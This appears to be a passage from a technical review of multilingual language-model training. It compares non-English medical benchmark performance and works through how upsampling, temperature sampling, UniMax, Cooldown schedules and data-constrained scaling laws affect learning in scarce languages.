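The leading commercial models now answer medical and scientific questions nearly as well in other languages with plenty of text as they do in English. *Sci-Rho* (2026), a set of science and mathematics problems that include images, shows almost no loss for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 in any of the languages it covers. Smaller open models did noticeably worse outside English, especially in Swahili. In the medical tests by Chen and colleagues, even the commercial models lost 6 to 13 points in Zulu.

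Open models lag well behind closed ones, only partly because the open models Chen and colleagues tested were older. The open model Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o4-mini both came out in April 2025, but Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode scored 51 points lower in Zulu than in English, while o4-mini scored 10 points lower. Open models matter here because they are the ones most medical teams can train further.

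The gap is much wider in languages with very little text. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, GPT-5.4 scored 99% in Peruvian Spanish and 28% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. Every commercial model compared scored at least 66 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The questions aren't scientific, but a model that does poorly on everyday questions in Ekpeye is unlikely to do well on medical ones.

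Models can also score higher in other languages by reasoning in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that most of the models it examined wrote their intermediate reasoning mainly in English, even when they answered in the user's language. Reasoning in English seems to help more in science than in simple mathematics. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) compares reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. English had a much larger advantage on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than on school mathematics problems. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Southeast Asian languages.

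A good score in French may reflect cross-lingual transfer from English papers. If so, a developer may not need French papers to teach the model every fact. The score is weaker evidence that the model can write well about medicine in French.

Extra training can narrow the gap in small models. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on medical questions in 12 languages, and its average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.3%. The gains were especially large in the African languages. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the test's format, since the training data drew on the same collections as the test questions.

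Letting a model look things up can also help. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that searching the web in both English and the user's language brought accuracy in Basque and Kazakh close to that in languages such as Spanish and French. PubMed was less useful because it has too little text in languages other than English.

### Other reasons for a low score

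Most of these tests, like the seven-language evaluation of BioMistral, use translated questions. Chen and colleagues compared scores on machine-translated questions before and after experts revised them. The revisions changed scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, in either direction. Reviewers altered only about 1% of the words in Zulu, and each model answered each question only once, so part of that change is probably random variation. A gap of 2 or 3 points is therefore too small to mean much, but translation can't plausibly explain a gap of 50.

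Models' performance also depends on the language in which a question was first written. Yang and colleagues found that when questions were first written in English, most models did significantly worse in other languages, even ones with plenty of text. When questions were first written in Spanish, the differences among languages with plenty of text were much smaller. Some of English's apparent lead may therefore come from comparing original questions with translations. Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were far behind in both cases.

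A low score can also mean that a model failed to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues told the models, in the language of the question, to reply with a single letter. On a task with two options, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode scored only 35% in Zulu, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of its replies didn't count as answers. This is still a failure in Zulu, but it is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

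Tokenisation may explain some of the remaining gap. Yang and colleagues list it as a likely cause, along with the shortage of general and medical text in some languages. A model that splits Zulu words into many small fragments has to work out their meaning from tokens that also appear in many unrelated words. None of the medical comparisons changed only the tokeniser, so they can't show how large this effect is.

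A specialist model also inherits strengths and weaknesses from the general model it was built on. HuatuoGPT-o1 did poorly in Zulu, for instance, but its general model, Qwen2.5, did even worse, so the result is no evidence that medical training harmed its Zulu. Yang and colleagues found that models developed in China did particularly well in Chinese, which they attribute to adaptation to that language. A developer could easily mistake such an advantage for the effect of a better mix of medical papers.

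Medical practice differs between countries too, and translating a question doesn't change which answer is marked correct. The exam questions in these tests come largely from Spain, the United States and China. A model that learned Japanese practice from Japanese papers could lose marks for an answer that is right in Japan.

Doctors also differ in how much English they use. A Thai clinician told Chen and colleagues that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors keep the English ones. A test that translates every term may be harder to understand than the notes a Thai doctor writes.

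## How upsampling changes training

The change in each language's share of training after upsampling is easy to calculate, but the effect on learning is harder to work out. Upsampling helps a model learn a rare language faster than loss weighting does, but it also makes the model more likely to memorise the little text there is.

### From repetitions to shares

Suppose that a fraction s of a corpus is in languages other than English, and that a developer repeats this text k times for each pass through the English text. If the original corpus has size 1, the model now reads ks of non-English text and 1 − s of English. These add up to 1 + (k − 1)s, so the new non-English share is:

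s′ = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

Labrak and colleagues put the non-English share of PubMed Central at 1.25%. Repeating the non-English text ten times raises its share to about 11.2% (0.125 / 1.1125) and lowers the English share from 98.75% to about 88.8%. If the original non-English share is 2%, as Touchent and colleagues estimate, the same ten repetitions raise it to 16.9%. These calculations assume that articles in every language have about the same number of tokens.

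The ten repetitions are relative to one reading of each English page. If the training budget covers only one pass over the original corpus, the developer has to divide both repetition counts by 1.1125. The model then reads each non-English page about nine times and about 90% of the English pages once.

Each additional repetition of the non-English text increases its share of the training text by less than the one before. Going from one reading to ten adds about ten percentage points, but reaching one half takes 79 readings.

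### Setting shares by temperature

A sampling temperature, written τ, sets the shares by a formula. If language i has nᵢ tokens, its share of training is proportional to nᵢ^(1/τ):

pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/τ)

The shares even out as τ rises because the exponent 1/τ shrinks towards zero and every nᵢ^(1/τ) approaches 1.

A common setting is τ = 3.33, which makes the exponent 0.3. In the PubMed Central example, 0.0125 to the power of 0.3 is about 0.27, and 0.9875 to the power of 0.3 is almost 1. The non-English share is therefore about 0.27 / 1.27, or 21%. With a budget of one natural pass, the model trains on each non-English page about 17 times. The table gives the results for other temperatures with the same budget.

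| Temperature | Non-English share | Readings of each non-English page | Average readings of each English page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.43 | 4.5% | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| 3.33 | 21.2% | 17 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 29.4% | 24 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 48.9% | 39 | 0.52 |

The table treats all non-English text as one group, and the results of temperature sampling depend heavily on that choice. If the formula counted the archive's nine other languages separately and each had the same amount of text, a temperature of 3.33 would raise their combined share to about 56%, and the model would read each of their pages more than 40 times. With unequal amounts, the share would be between 21% and 56%. Grouping doesn't affect the share when the number of repetitions is fixed. For example, repeating all the non-English text ten times gives 11.2% however the developer groups it.

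Papers often report the exponent, usually called α, instead of the temperature, τ. An α of 0.3 is equivalent to a τ of 3.33. Temperature sampling is still in use. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of languages used in Southeast Asia. English would have made up 94.3% of that mix under natural sampling.

### How developers chose their settings

The value of 3.33 became common through XLM-R. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained versions of a 100-language model on Wikipedia with different exponents in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). Weaker upsampling improved accuracy in English and French but reduced it in Swahili and Urdu. They chose an exponent of 0.3, or 1/3.33, because it gave the best overall result.

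A year later, *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) called the choice a zero-sum game. If a model trains on a small language too often, it may overfit, getting better at the training text but worse at new text in that language. But it won't learn a large language well enough if it sees too little of it. Xue, Constant and colleagues tried three temperatures on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and tested it on XNLI, the sentence-classification test that Patra and colleagues later used. Average accuracy was 81.1% at a temperature of 3.33 and 80.7% at both 1.43 and 5.

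The averages were close, but individual languages changed more. Lowering the temperature from 3.33 to 1.43 raised Russian accuracy from 81.5% to 82.8% but cut Swahili accuracy from 75.4% to 70.6%. The best temperature therefore depends on which languages the developer cares about most.

A single temperature also gives a developer little control over how many times a model trains on the same text in the smallest languages. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *UniMax* that with a temperature of 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, the values used for mT5, a model would train on the text of the smallest languages in the corpus more than 100 times. Their sampling method, also called UniMax, limits each language to N passes through its text. It works through the languages from smallest to largest and offers each an equal share of the remaining budget. A language that would need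 more than N passes to fill its share gets only N, and the unused budget goes to the larger languages.

In the PubMed Central example, with a budget of one natural pass and an N of 10, UniMax would give non-English text 12.5% of training and English 87.5%. The split would be the same whether non-English text were treated as one group or as nine equal ones, because each group would reach the limit of 10 passes.

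Chung and colleagues also found that the risk of overfitting grows with model size. They trained models of three sizes at a temperature of 3.33 and tracked the validation loss in Yoruba, the language with the least data. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the next showed a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, showed a lot. When they trained the smallest model for longer, it overfitted too. A temperature that works well in a trial run with a smaller model or shorter training may therefore be too high for the final model.

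On a question-answering test, UniMax scored higher on average than temperatures of 1 and 3.33 at all three sizes, though its lead over 3.33 was small in the longer training run (83.1 against 82.8). The maximum number of times the model could read the same text made little difference, with scores of 82.2 for one reading, 81.5 for five and 81.8 for ten. The next section covers scaling laws for how soon repeated text stops helping.

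English made up 47.7% of training under natural sampling and about 1% under UniMax, yet the largest models' English scores were only about 1% lower with UniMax. Chung and colleagues attribute this small loss to cross-lingual transfer into English. But they also trained each model on example questions in every test language, including English, before testing it, which may have hidden some of the difference.

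### When upsampling and loss weighting are equivalent

Li and colleagues proved that upsampling and loss weighting are equivalent under full gradient descent, an idealised form of training, but not under the kind of training that developers use. Researchers have often treated the two as interchangeable.

At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Full gradient descent uses the entire corpus to compute the gradient for every step.

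The proof compares the average loss that each method reduces. Let aᵢ be the natural share of language i, pᵢ its share after upsampling, and Lᵢ the model's average loss on text in that language. Under upsampling, a random passage is in language i with probability pᵢ, so the average loss is Σ pᵢLᵢ. Under loss weighting, the passage is in language i with probability aᵢ, and the developer multiplies its loss by a weight wᵢ, so the average is Σ aᵢwᵢLᵢ.

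If each weight is pᵢ / aᵢ, the natural shares cancel out and the second sum becomes Σ pᵢLᵢ, the same as the first. The sums are equal for any model parameters, so their gradients are equal too. Two models that start with the same parameters and take steps of the same size will therefore stay identical throughout training.

In the tenfold example, the weight for non-English text is 11.2 / 1.25, or about 9, and the weight for English is 88.8 / 98.75, or about 0.9. The proof assumes that the algorithm reads all the text before each step, so it doesn't cover a budget that runs out after one pass, as in the hundred-page corpus.

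### Why loss weighting is noisier

Computing the gradient over a whole corpus before each step would take far too long, so developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text. Upsampling a language and weighting its loss more heavily both give estimates that are right on average, but the estimates vary more from batch to batch with loss weighting.

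Suppose each batch has 100 passages. Under loss weighting with a natural share of 1.25%, about 28% of batches contain only English text. Another batch might contain three non-English passages, each with a weight of 9. With upsampling, a typical batch has about 11 non-English passages, each counted once, and fewer than one batch in 100,000 has none.

In the second proof, Li and colleagues measure this scatter by its variance. Because both methods have the same average gradient, the one with the larger average squared gradient has the larger variance. They show that loss weighting multiplies the average squared gradient by Σ pᵢ² / aᵢ, which is never less than 1. This factor is 1.8 in the tenfold example, 4.2 at a temperature of 3.33, and 7.4 at a temperature of 5, so loss weighting becomes noisier as the developer gives more emphasis to the small languages.

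The proof has a gap because it assumes that squared gradients are equally large in every language. In the tenfold example, upsampling would have the higher variance if squared gradients were on average more than ten times as large for English passages as for other passages. This seems unlikely, since gradients tend to be larger for text that a model predicts poorly, but it means the theorem doesn't always hold.

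### Faster learning and overfitting in Romanian

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training models to translate from English into two languages at once. One was always Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, and the other was either French, with 40 million, or Czech, with 56 million. Romanian made up about 1.5% of the French-Romanian data, close to the non-English share of PubMed Central.

In the runs with Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient's size across batches was 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with upsampling. Upsampling also reduced validation loss faster at all three temperatures tested (2, 3 and 5), and the difference grew with the temperature. With enough training, though, both methods reached the same loss. Upsampling therefore helps most when training is too short for loss weighting to reach that loss.

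At sampling temperatures of 3 and 5, a model trained on French and Romanian began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. At a temperature of 5, Romanian takes up about 30% of training, so the model reads each Romanian sentence about 20 times as often as it would under natural sampling. The developer must then either stop early, which leaves the model undertrained in French, or continue, which makes its Romanian worse.

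### The Cooldown schedule

Li and colleagues proposed a schedule called Cooldown to learn quickly early in training without overfitting later. The developer trains at a high temperature, then lowers it to 1 at a fixed point. In the main experiments, the temperature was 5 for the first half of training and 1 for the second.

They tested it on translation from English into nine languages. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

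| BLEU | Spanish | Italian | Hausa | Kazakh | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 1 million | 1 million | 102,000 | 83,000 | 76,000 |
| Natural distribution | 38.9 | 32.8 | 41.9 | 22.4 | 10.8 |
| Temperature of 5 throughout | 36.9 | 30.7 | 46.3 | 26.8 | 9.4 |
| Cooldown | 38.7 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 26.0 | 11.0 |

Constant upsampling raised scores in Hausa and Kazakh but lowered them by about 2 points each in Spanish and Italian. Uyghur, the language with the least text, also scored lower than under natural sampling, which is consistent with overfitting. Cooldown kept most or all of the gains and lost only 0.2 points in Spanish and 0.6 in Italian. The paper reports the average gain over natural sampling in small languages as 3.1 points in one place and 2.0 in another. The higher figure covers only Hausa, Kazakh and Uyghur.

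Li and colleagues then trained language models on web text in English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, and compared Cooldown with three other methods. The first was a version of UniMax. The published method sets the shares before training and keeps them fixed, but they describe a schedule that samples the small languages heavily at first and drops each one once it reaches its limit. The second was Order Matters, a 2023 method from Choi and colleagues that starts with only the languages that have plenty of text and adds the small ones near the end. The third, DoReMi, uses small trial models to find good shares for the large one.

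| Validation loss (lower is better) | English | Italian | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 2.67 | 3.10 | 4.23 | 4.09 |
| Temperature of 5 throughout | 2.91 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Temperature of 100 throughout | 3.02 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| UniMax, small languages early | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 3.06 |
| Order Matters, small languages late | 2.77 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
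| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| DoReMi | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.89 |

Cooldown cut the loss in Chinese from 4.23 to 2.56 and raised it in English by only 0.08. DoReMi did slightly better in Chinese and Swahili but worse in English, and it requires extra trial models.

The gain probably came from giving Chinese a larger share of the training text, not from repeating it. Chinese has only about 1.3% of the tokens in these four languages, but that is 39 billion tokens. At a temperature of 5, the model would have to read about 200 billion tokens in all before it had to repeat any Chinese. PubMed Central has a similar non-English share, but the result may not carry over, because a developer who raises that share has to start repeating text much sooner.

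It also isn't clear why Cooldown did so well. It beat a constant temperature of 5 in Swahili even though it used much less Swahili text. Overfitting doesn't seem to explain this, because raising the temperature to 100, which adds still more Swahili, lowered the loss from 3.12 to 3.01. The extra English in the second half of training may have helped through cross-lingual transfer, but the experiment can't separate this from other causes. The paper also gives two different English losses for Cooldown, 2.75 and 2.59, even though the figures for the other three languages are identical in both places.

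### Small languages early or late

UniMax, as Li and colleagues describe it, and Order Matters differ on when to train a model on its rarest text. Early exposure gives the model more time to build on what it learns, while late exposure limits repetition and lets the model apply skills it has already learned from other languages.

The early schedule did better in Chinese and Swahili, the late one did better in English and Italian, and the two were almost level in translation, so the table doesn't show which schedule is better overall. The number of times the model reads each language may also differ between the schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

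Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test with translation into Chinese and Romanian. One model trained at a temperature of 5 for 15,000 steps and then at 1 for another 15,000, while the other used the reverse order. The model that started at 5 learned Romanian faster and ended with a lower loss, while performing almost as well in Chinese. One of the paper's headings states the opposite, but its text and results both support lowering the temperature during training. The test covered only one pair of languages and one high temperature, so it's fairly weak evidence for a general rule.

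Lowering the temperature in many small steps led to higher validation loss in all four languages than Cooldown's single sudden drop. In Chinese, two of these gradual schedules reached losses of 2.85 and 3.35, compared with 2.56 for Cooldown. The experiments did not include a wide search for the best schedule, and for the language models they measured only validation loss, not performance on practical tasks.

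### Newer schedules

More recent models use both orders. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained *mmBERT*, a multilingual encoder, in three stages and upsampled small languages more strongly each time. They call their settings of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 temperatures, but these are exponents, equivalent to a τ of 1.43, 2 and 3.33.

| Stage of mmBERT's training | Tokens | Languages | Temperature (τ) | English share |
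|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 1.43 | 34.5% |
| Second | 600 billion | 110 | 2 | 12.1% |
| Final, version with all languages | 100 billion | 1,833 | 3.33 | 10.2% |

Marone and colleagues added the smallest languages only at the end of training to avoid using the same text in those languages more than about five times. They also expected the model to learn a language such as Faroese quickly if it had already been trained on a related one, such as Icelandic.

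One experiment tested the late additions by comparing two versions of the final training stage, one with 110 languages and one with all 1,833. On a 100-point scale, the version with more languages scored 12.1 points higher on questions in Tigrinya and 15.4 points higher on questions in Faroese. So a model can learn something useful about a language from brief training at the end. But the experiment compared late exposure with none, so it can't show that late exposure is better than early exposure. The sampling temperatures applied only to web text, and the scientific papers in the mix came from English collections such as peS2o.

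*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a schedule closer to Cooldown, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 languages. Its developers first tried temperature sampling and UniMax. Both helped the smaller languages but made the model worse in English and Russian, the two languages that mattered most to them, so they kept the natural distribution. They then raised the share of English from about 37% of tokens in the first stage to about 70% in the second.

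A model trained on a fixed mix with more than 70% English was ahead of the two-stage model in English during the first stage. The two-stage model caught up after the mix changed and kept its lead in other languages. Its second stage also replaced much of the lower-quality web text with better material, so the order of the languages may not be the only cause of the gain.

Another approach adjusts each language's share automatically during training. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) applies this to realignment, an extra step that brings a model's representations of different languages closer together. In languages with a medium amount of text, XLM-R lost 0.6 points with equal sampling and 0.3 with adaptive sampling. Both losses are small, and realignment is very different from pre-training on scientific papers.

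Researchers are still testing how much order matters. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) tests it in small models, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which a later section covers, tests it on general web text. None of these schedules starts from the same point as a typical medical model, which has already learned a good deal of everyday French before training on its first French paper. Early training on French may matter less for such a model, since it doesn't have to learn the language from scratch.

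## What scaling laws predict for repeated text and added languages

Scaling laws predict that a model gains almost as much from a second pass over a text as from new text of the same length. Later passes help less and can eventually do harm. More passes are useful when most of the training mix is new. Small models trained on a little German and plenty of English did best in German after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German text. Adding whole languages moderately worsens a model's results, but a larger model can offset this. Nearly all of this evidence comes from web text, and most of it concerns loss rather than performance on practical tasks.

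### A formula for loss

Once researchers have fitted a scaling law to the results of many training runs, they can use it to predict the loss of runs they haven't tried. The best-known example, the Chinchilla law of 2022, has three terms:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as a floor that no amount of training can lower, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

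In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to English web text and found a floor of 0.67 and exponents of 0.41. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.00, of which 0.10 comes from the model's size and 0.23 from the amount of text. Doubling the amount of text would lower the loss by about 0.06, and doubling the model's size would lower it by about 0.02. These losses are adjusted for vocabulary, so they aren't on the same scale as an ordinary loss per token.

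The Chinchilla law assumes that the model reads every token once and that all tokens are equally useful. Repeating French papers in a mostly English archive breaks both assumptions.

### How ATLAS counts text in several languages

ATLAS is a scaling law that accounts for repeated text and multiple languages. Longpre and colleagues based it on 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on one, two, or many languages from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. The researchers measured loss in 48 languages but used no scientific corpus or practical tasks.

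Their formula replaces D, the number of tokens, with a quantity called effective data:

D_eff = S(D_target) + Σᵢ vᵢ S(Dᵢ) + v_other S(D_other)

The first term counts text in the target language, such as French. The second counts text in the three languages that appeared most often alongside French in the training mixes, each with its own fitted weight, v. If the weight for English were 0.2, five tokens of English would help the model's French as much as one new token of French. The third term groups all remaining languages under a single weight. The function S reduces the value of repeated text.

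Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on language mixes left out of the fitting. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. ATLAS scored 0.82, but only 0.66 without the separate weights for the three main languages. An earlier law by He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, scored 0.70. Under that law, the loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the mix, whatever the other languages are. A newer alternative, *ShapleyLaw* (2026), uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an improvement among the languages in the mix.

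### What ten readings are worth

In ATLAS, the first reading of a text counts in full. If the model reads U unique tokens k times, their total value is:

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(k − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses value. Longpre and colleagues don't report the value they fitted, but the earlier *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula in a different notation, and its result is equivalent to a λ of about 0.067. The table shows how much new text the repeated text would be worth, as a multiple of the unique text.

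| Readings | λ = 0.067 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One of the largest was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens once. Returns diminished sharply after about 16 passes through the same text.

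In the hundred-page corpus from the first section, reading the French page ten times pushes out nine English pages. Under the ATLAS formula, if λ is 0.067, those ten readings are worth 7.8 new French pages, a gain of 6.8 over a single reading. The model's French then improves if an English page is worth less than about three-quarters of a new French page. If λ is 1, the gain is only one page, and upsampling makes the model's French worse if an English page is worth more than a ninth of a new French page. A developer therefore needs to know both how fast repeats lose value and how much English text helps the model's French.

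The predicted increase in English loss is small. Training on 90 English pages instead of 99 raises the part of the loss that comes from limited text by about 4%. In the example with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that adds about 0.01 to the English loss. This estimate accounts only for the reduction in English text, so the effect of the added French text could make the actual increase larger or smaller.

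### When repetition does harm

The formula for S can't represent overfitting, because its value never falls as a text is repeated more times, whereas in practice repetition can raise loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on a text several times with models trained on the same text once. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the model trained on repeated text had the higher loss.

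Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

P × (k − 1) × N / U

It grows with each extra reading and with the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. P is a fitted constant that depends on the training settings. Strong weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero, reduced P by about 70%.

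They also tested how well the formula works for choosing a model's size and number of readings. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, a more detailed version of their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three readings as the best choice, while the law from Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven readings. The larger model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

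The best number of readings also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same one billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 readings for a model with 127 million parameters but after fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of readings stayed close to four on general web text. They trained without weight decay, so their models may have overfitted sooner than models trained with it.

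The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that reading each portion of the text several times in a row raised loss far more than making separate passes through the whole text. A developer who copies French papers ten times should therefore spread the copies through the corpus.

These experiments repeated all of the training text, whereas upsampling repeats only a small part of it, which can also do harm. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were new and 10% were repeats of a small sample (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). When the sample was 0.1% of the total and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as a model half its size.

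Repeated text did the most damage when it was repeated an intermediate number of times, and little when it was repeated only a few times or very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at intermediate numbers the repeated sample is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. With 3% repeated data, overall loss rose only as much as if the model were 15% smaller, but the model's ability to copy text already in its context fell as if it were up to three times smaller.

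Tenfold upsampling of PubMed Central's non-English text would make repeated text about 11% of training, close to the 10% in this experiment, but the model would read each text ten times instead of 100. That should be much safer for a model of the same size. But larger models reach the harmful range after fewer repeats. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that two repeats could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they assumed far less training than such models get. Their repeated sample was also the same kind of text as the rest, so the experiment measured the harm from repetition without the benefit of learning a rarer language.

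### Scarce German text in an English mix

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied a situation closer to that of a developer upsampling French. They trained small models on a limited amount of German, from 50 million to one billion tokens, mixed with English web text that never ran out. They varied the German share and measured how German loss changed as the German text was repeated. Across German and other kinds of scarce text, they completed more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters.

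The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of new English text, which keeps the model learning and delays overfitting. French and Swahili followed the same pattern. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower German loss at their best point.

These are the best numbers for German alone. The researchers also took the models with the lowest German loss and tested them on seven sets of questions in both languages.

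| Parameters | Unique German tokens | German accuracy (%) | English accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million | 50 million | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| 101 million | 1 billion | 38.6 | 39.7 |
| 192 million | 50 million | 37.8 | 46.4 |
| 192 million | 1 billion | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| 340 million | 50 million | 38.2 | 48.9 |
| 340 million | 1 billion | 41.8 | 47.0 |

With more German text available, the best German share was larger, and English accuracy fell by 4 points in the smallest model and about 2 in the 340-million-parameter model. The table has no model trained only on English, so it doesn't show the full drop in English accuracy from adding German. It also doesn't show how much of the drop came from German displacing English text and how much from interference between the two languages.

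Sedova and colleagues fitted a scaling law to choose the best share of scarce text in advance. Its recommendations wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with using the best mix. When they fitted the law to smaller models and applied it to the largest model trained on German, the waste was 58%. But the choice doesn't have to be exact, since a wide range of repeat counts in a related experiment gave results almost as good as the best.

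That experiment mixed scarce text from Wikipedia and from peS2o, the English-only corpus of scientific papers described earlier, into general web text. The researchers used the law fitted to two-language mixes to decide that the model should read the Wikipedia text 35 times and the peS2o text 17 times. This gave a lower average loss than the best mix that split the scarce text's share in proportion to each collection's size. The result suggests that findings about repetition can carry over from languages to scientific text, but the papers were in English and the model had only 101 million parameters. A seven-billion-parameter medical model is about nine times the size of the largest model in the study and would probably tolerate fewer repeats.

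### Which languages help each other

How much upsampling helps also depends on how much English text improves the model's French. Longpre and colleagues measured such transfer between languages by comparing two models with two billion parameters each. They trained one on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, and the other on equal amounts of the target language and a second language until it reached the same loss in the target language.

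If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the second language has neither helped nor hurt, and the transfer score is 0. If it needs only 75.6 billion, the score is +0.2. A negative score means the second language slowed learning of the target. The researchers measured fewer than 100 pairs this way and estimated the rest of their 1,444 scores from how a multilingual model's loss in each language changed when they trained it further on another language.

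English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language. French was among the top five for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi's later summary, *ATLAS: Practical scaling laws for multilingual models* (2026), suggests that these languages help so often because the web has so much good, varied text in them.

Language pairs that share a script also interfered with each other much less, with an average score of −0.23 compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so even pairs with the same script typically interfered a little. English slowed the learning of Chinese, for example, while Spanish helped Portuguese. English papers may therefore be more useful for building a French medical model than a Chinese one. Larger models showed less interference.

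The benefits were often not mutual. Across all language pairs, the score in one direction barely predicted the score in the other (the correlation was −0.11). French and Spanish affected each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not. Evidence that English papers improve a model's French therefore doesn't show that French papers improve its English.

Even with a negative score, a developer with little French text may do better to keep the English, because the alternative may be repeating the same French papers. Sedova and colleagues found that mixing in English helped their models' German when German text was scarce, but not when it was unlimited.

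### The curse of multilinguality

*Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) traces the term "curse of multilinguality" to Conneau and colleagues' work on XLM-R. At first, adding similar languages that have more text improves a model's performance in languages with little text. But each added language leaves less capacity for the others, and beyond a certain point performance falls in all of them.

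In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding other languages to the training text, using more than 10,000 small models in over 250 languages. A moderate amount of added text helped languages with little text, at best as much as having 33% more text in those languages would have. Languages with plenty of text consistently did worse. As the datasets grew, the added languages began to hurt languages with little text too, probably because the models, with at most 45 million parameters, ran out of capacity.

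Longpre and colleagues measured the effect in much larger models, using mixes of 4 to 50 languages. If K is the number of languages and D is now the number of tokens in each one, their formula is:

L = E + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

The estimates are 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore increases the part of the loss that comes from limited model size by about 16%. It reduces the part that comes from limited text by about 5%, because text in one language also helps the model learn others.

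To quadruple the number of languages while keeping the loss in each the same, a developer would need about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language would have 32% less text than before, but training would take about 3.8 times as much compute. For twice as many languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi estimate that a developer would need 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens.

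These figures assume that every language gets an equal share of training, and the formula ignores repetition. Both are problems for an archive as heavily English as PubMed Central. Upsampling French there also leaves K, the number of languages, unchanged, because the archive already has some French. The formula is more useful to a developer who wants to add languages that the archive lacks and has enough text in each.

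In the multilingual runs, English needed the most additional computing to reach a given loss. Longpre and colleagues explain that English gains less from other languages than they gain from English. English made up only about 5% of the training data in those runs, so the additional computing needed is probably much smaller for a medical model still trained mostly on English.

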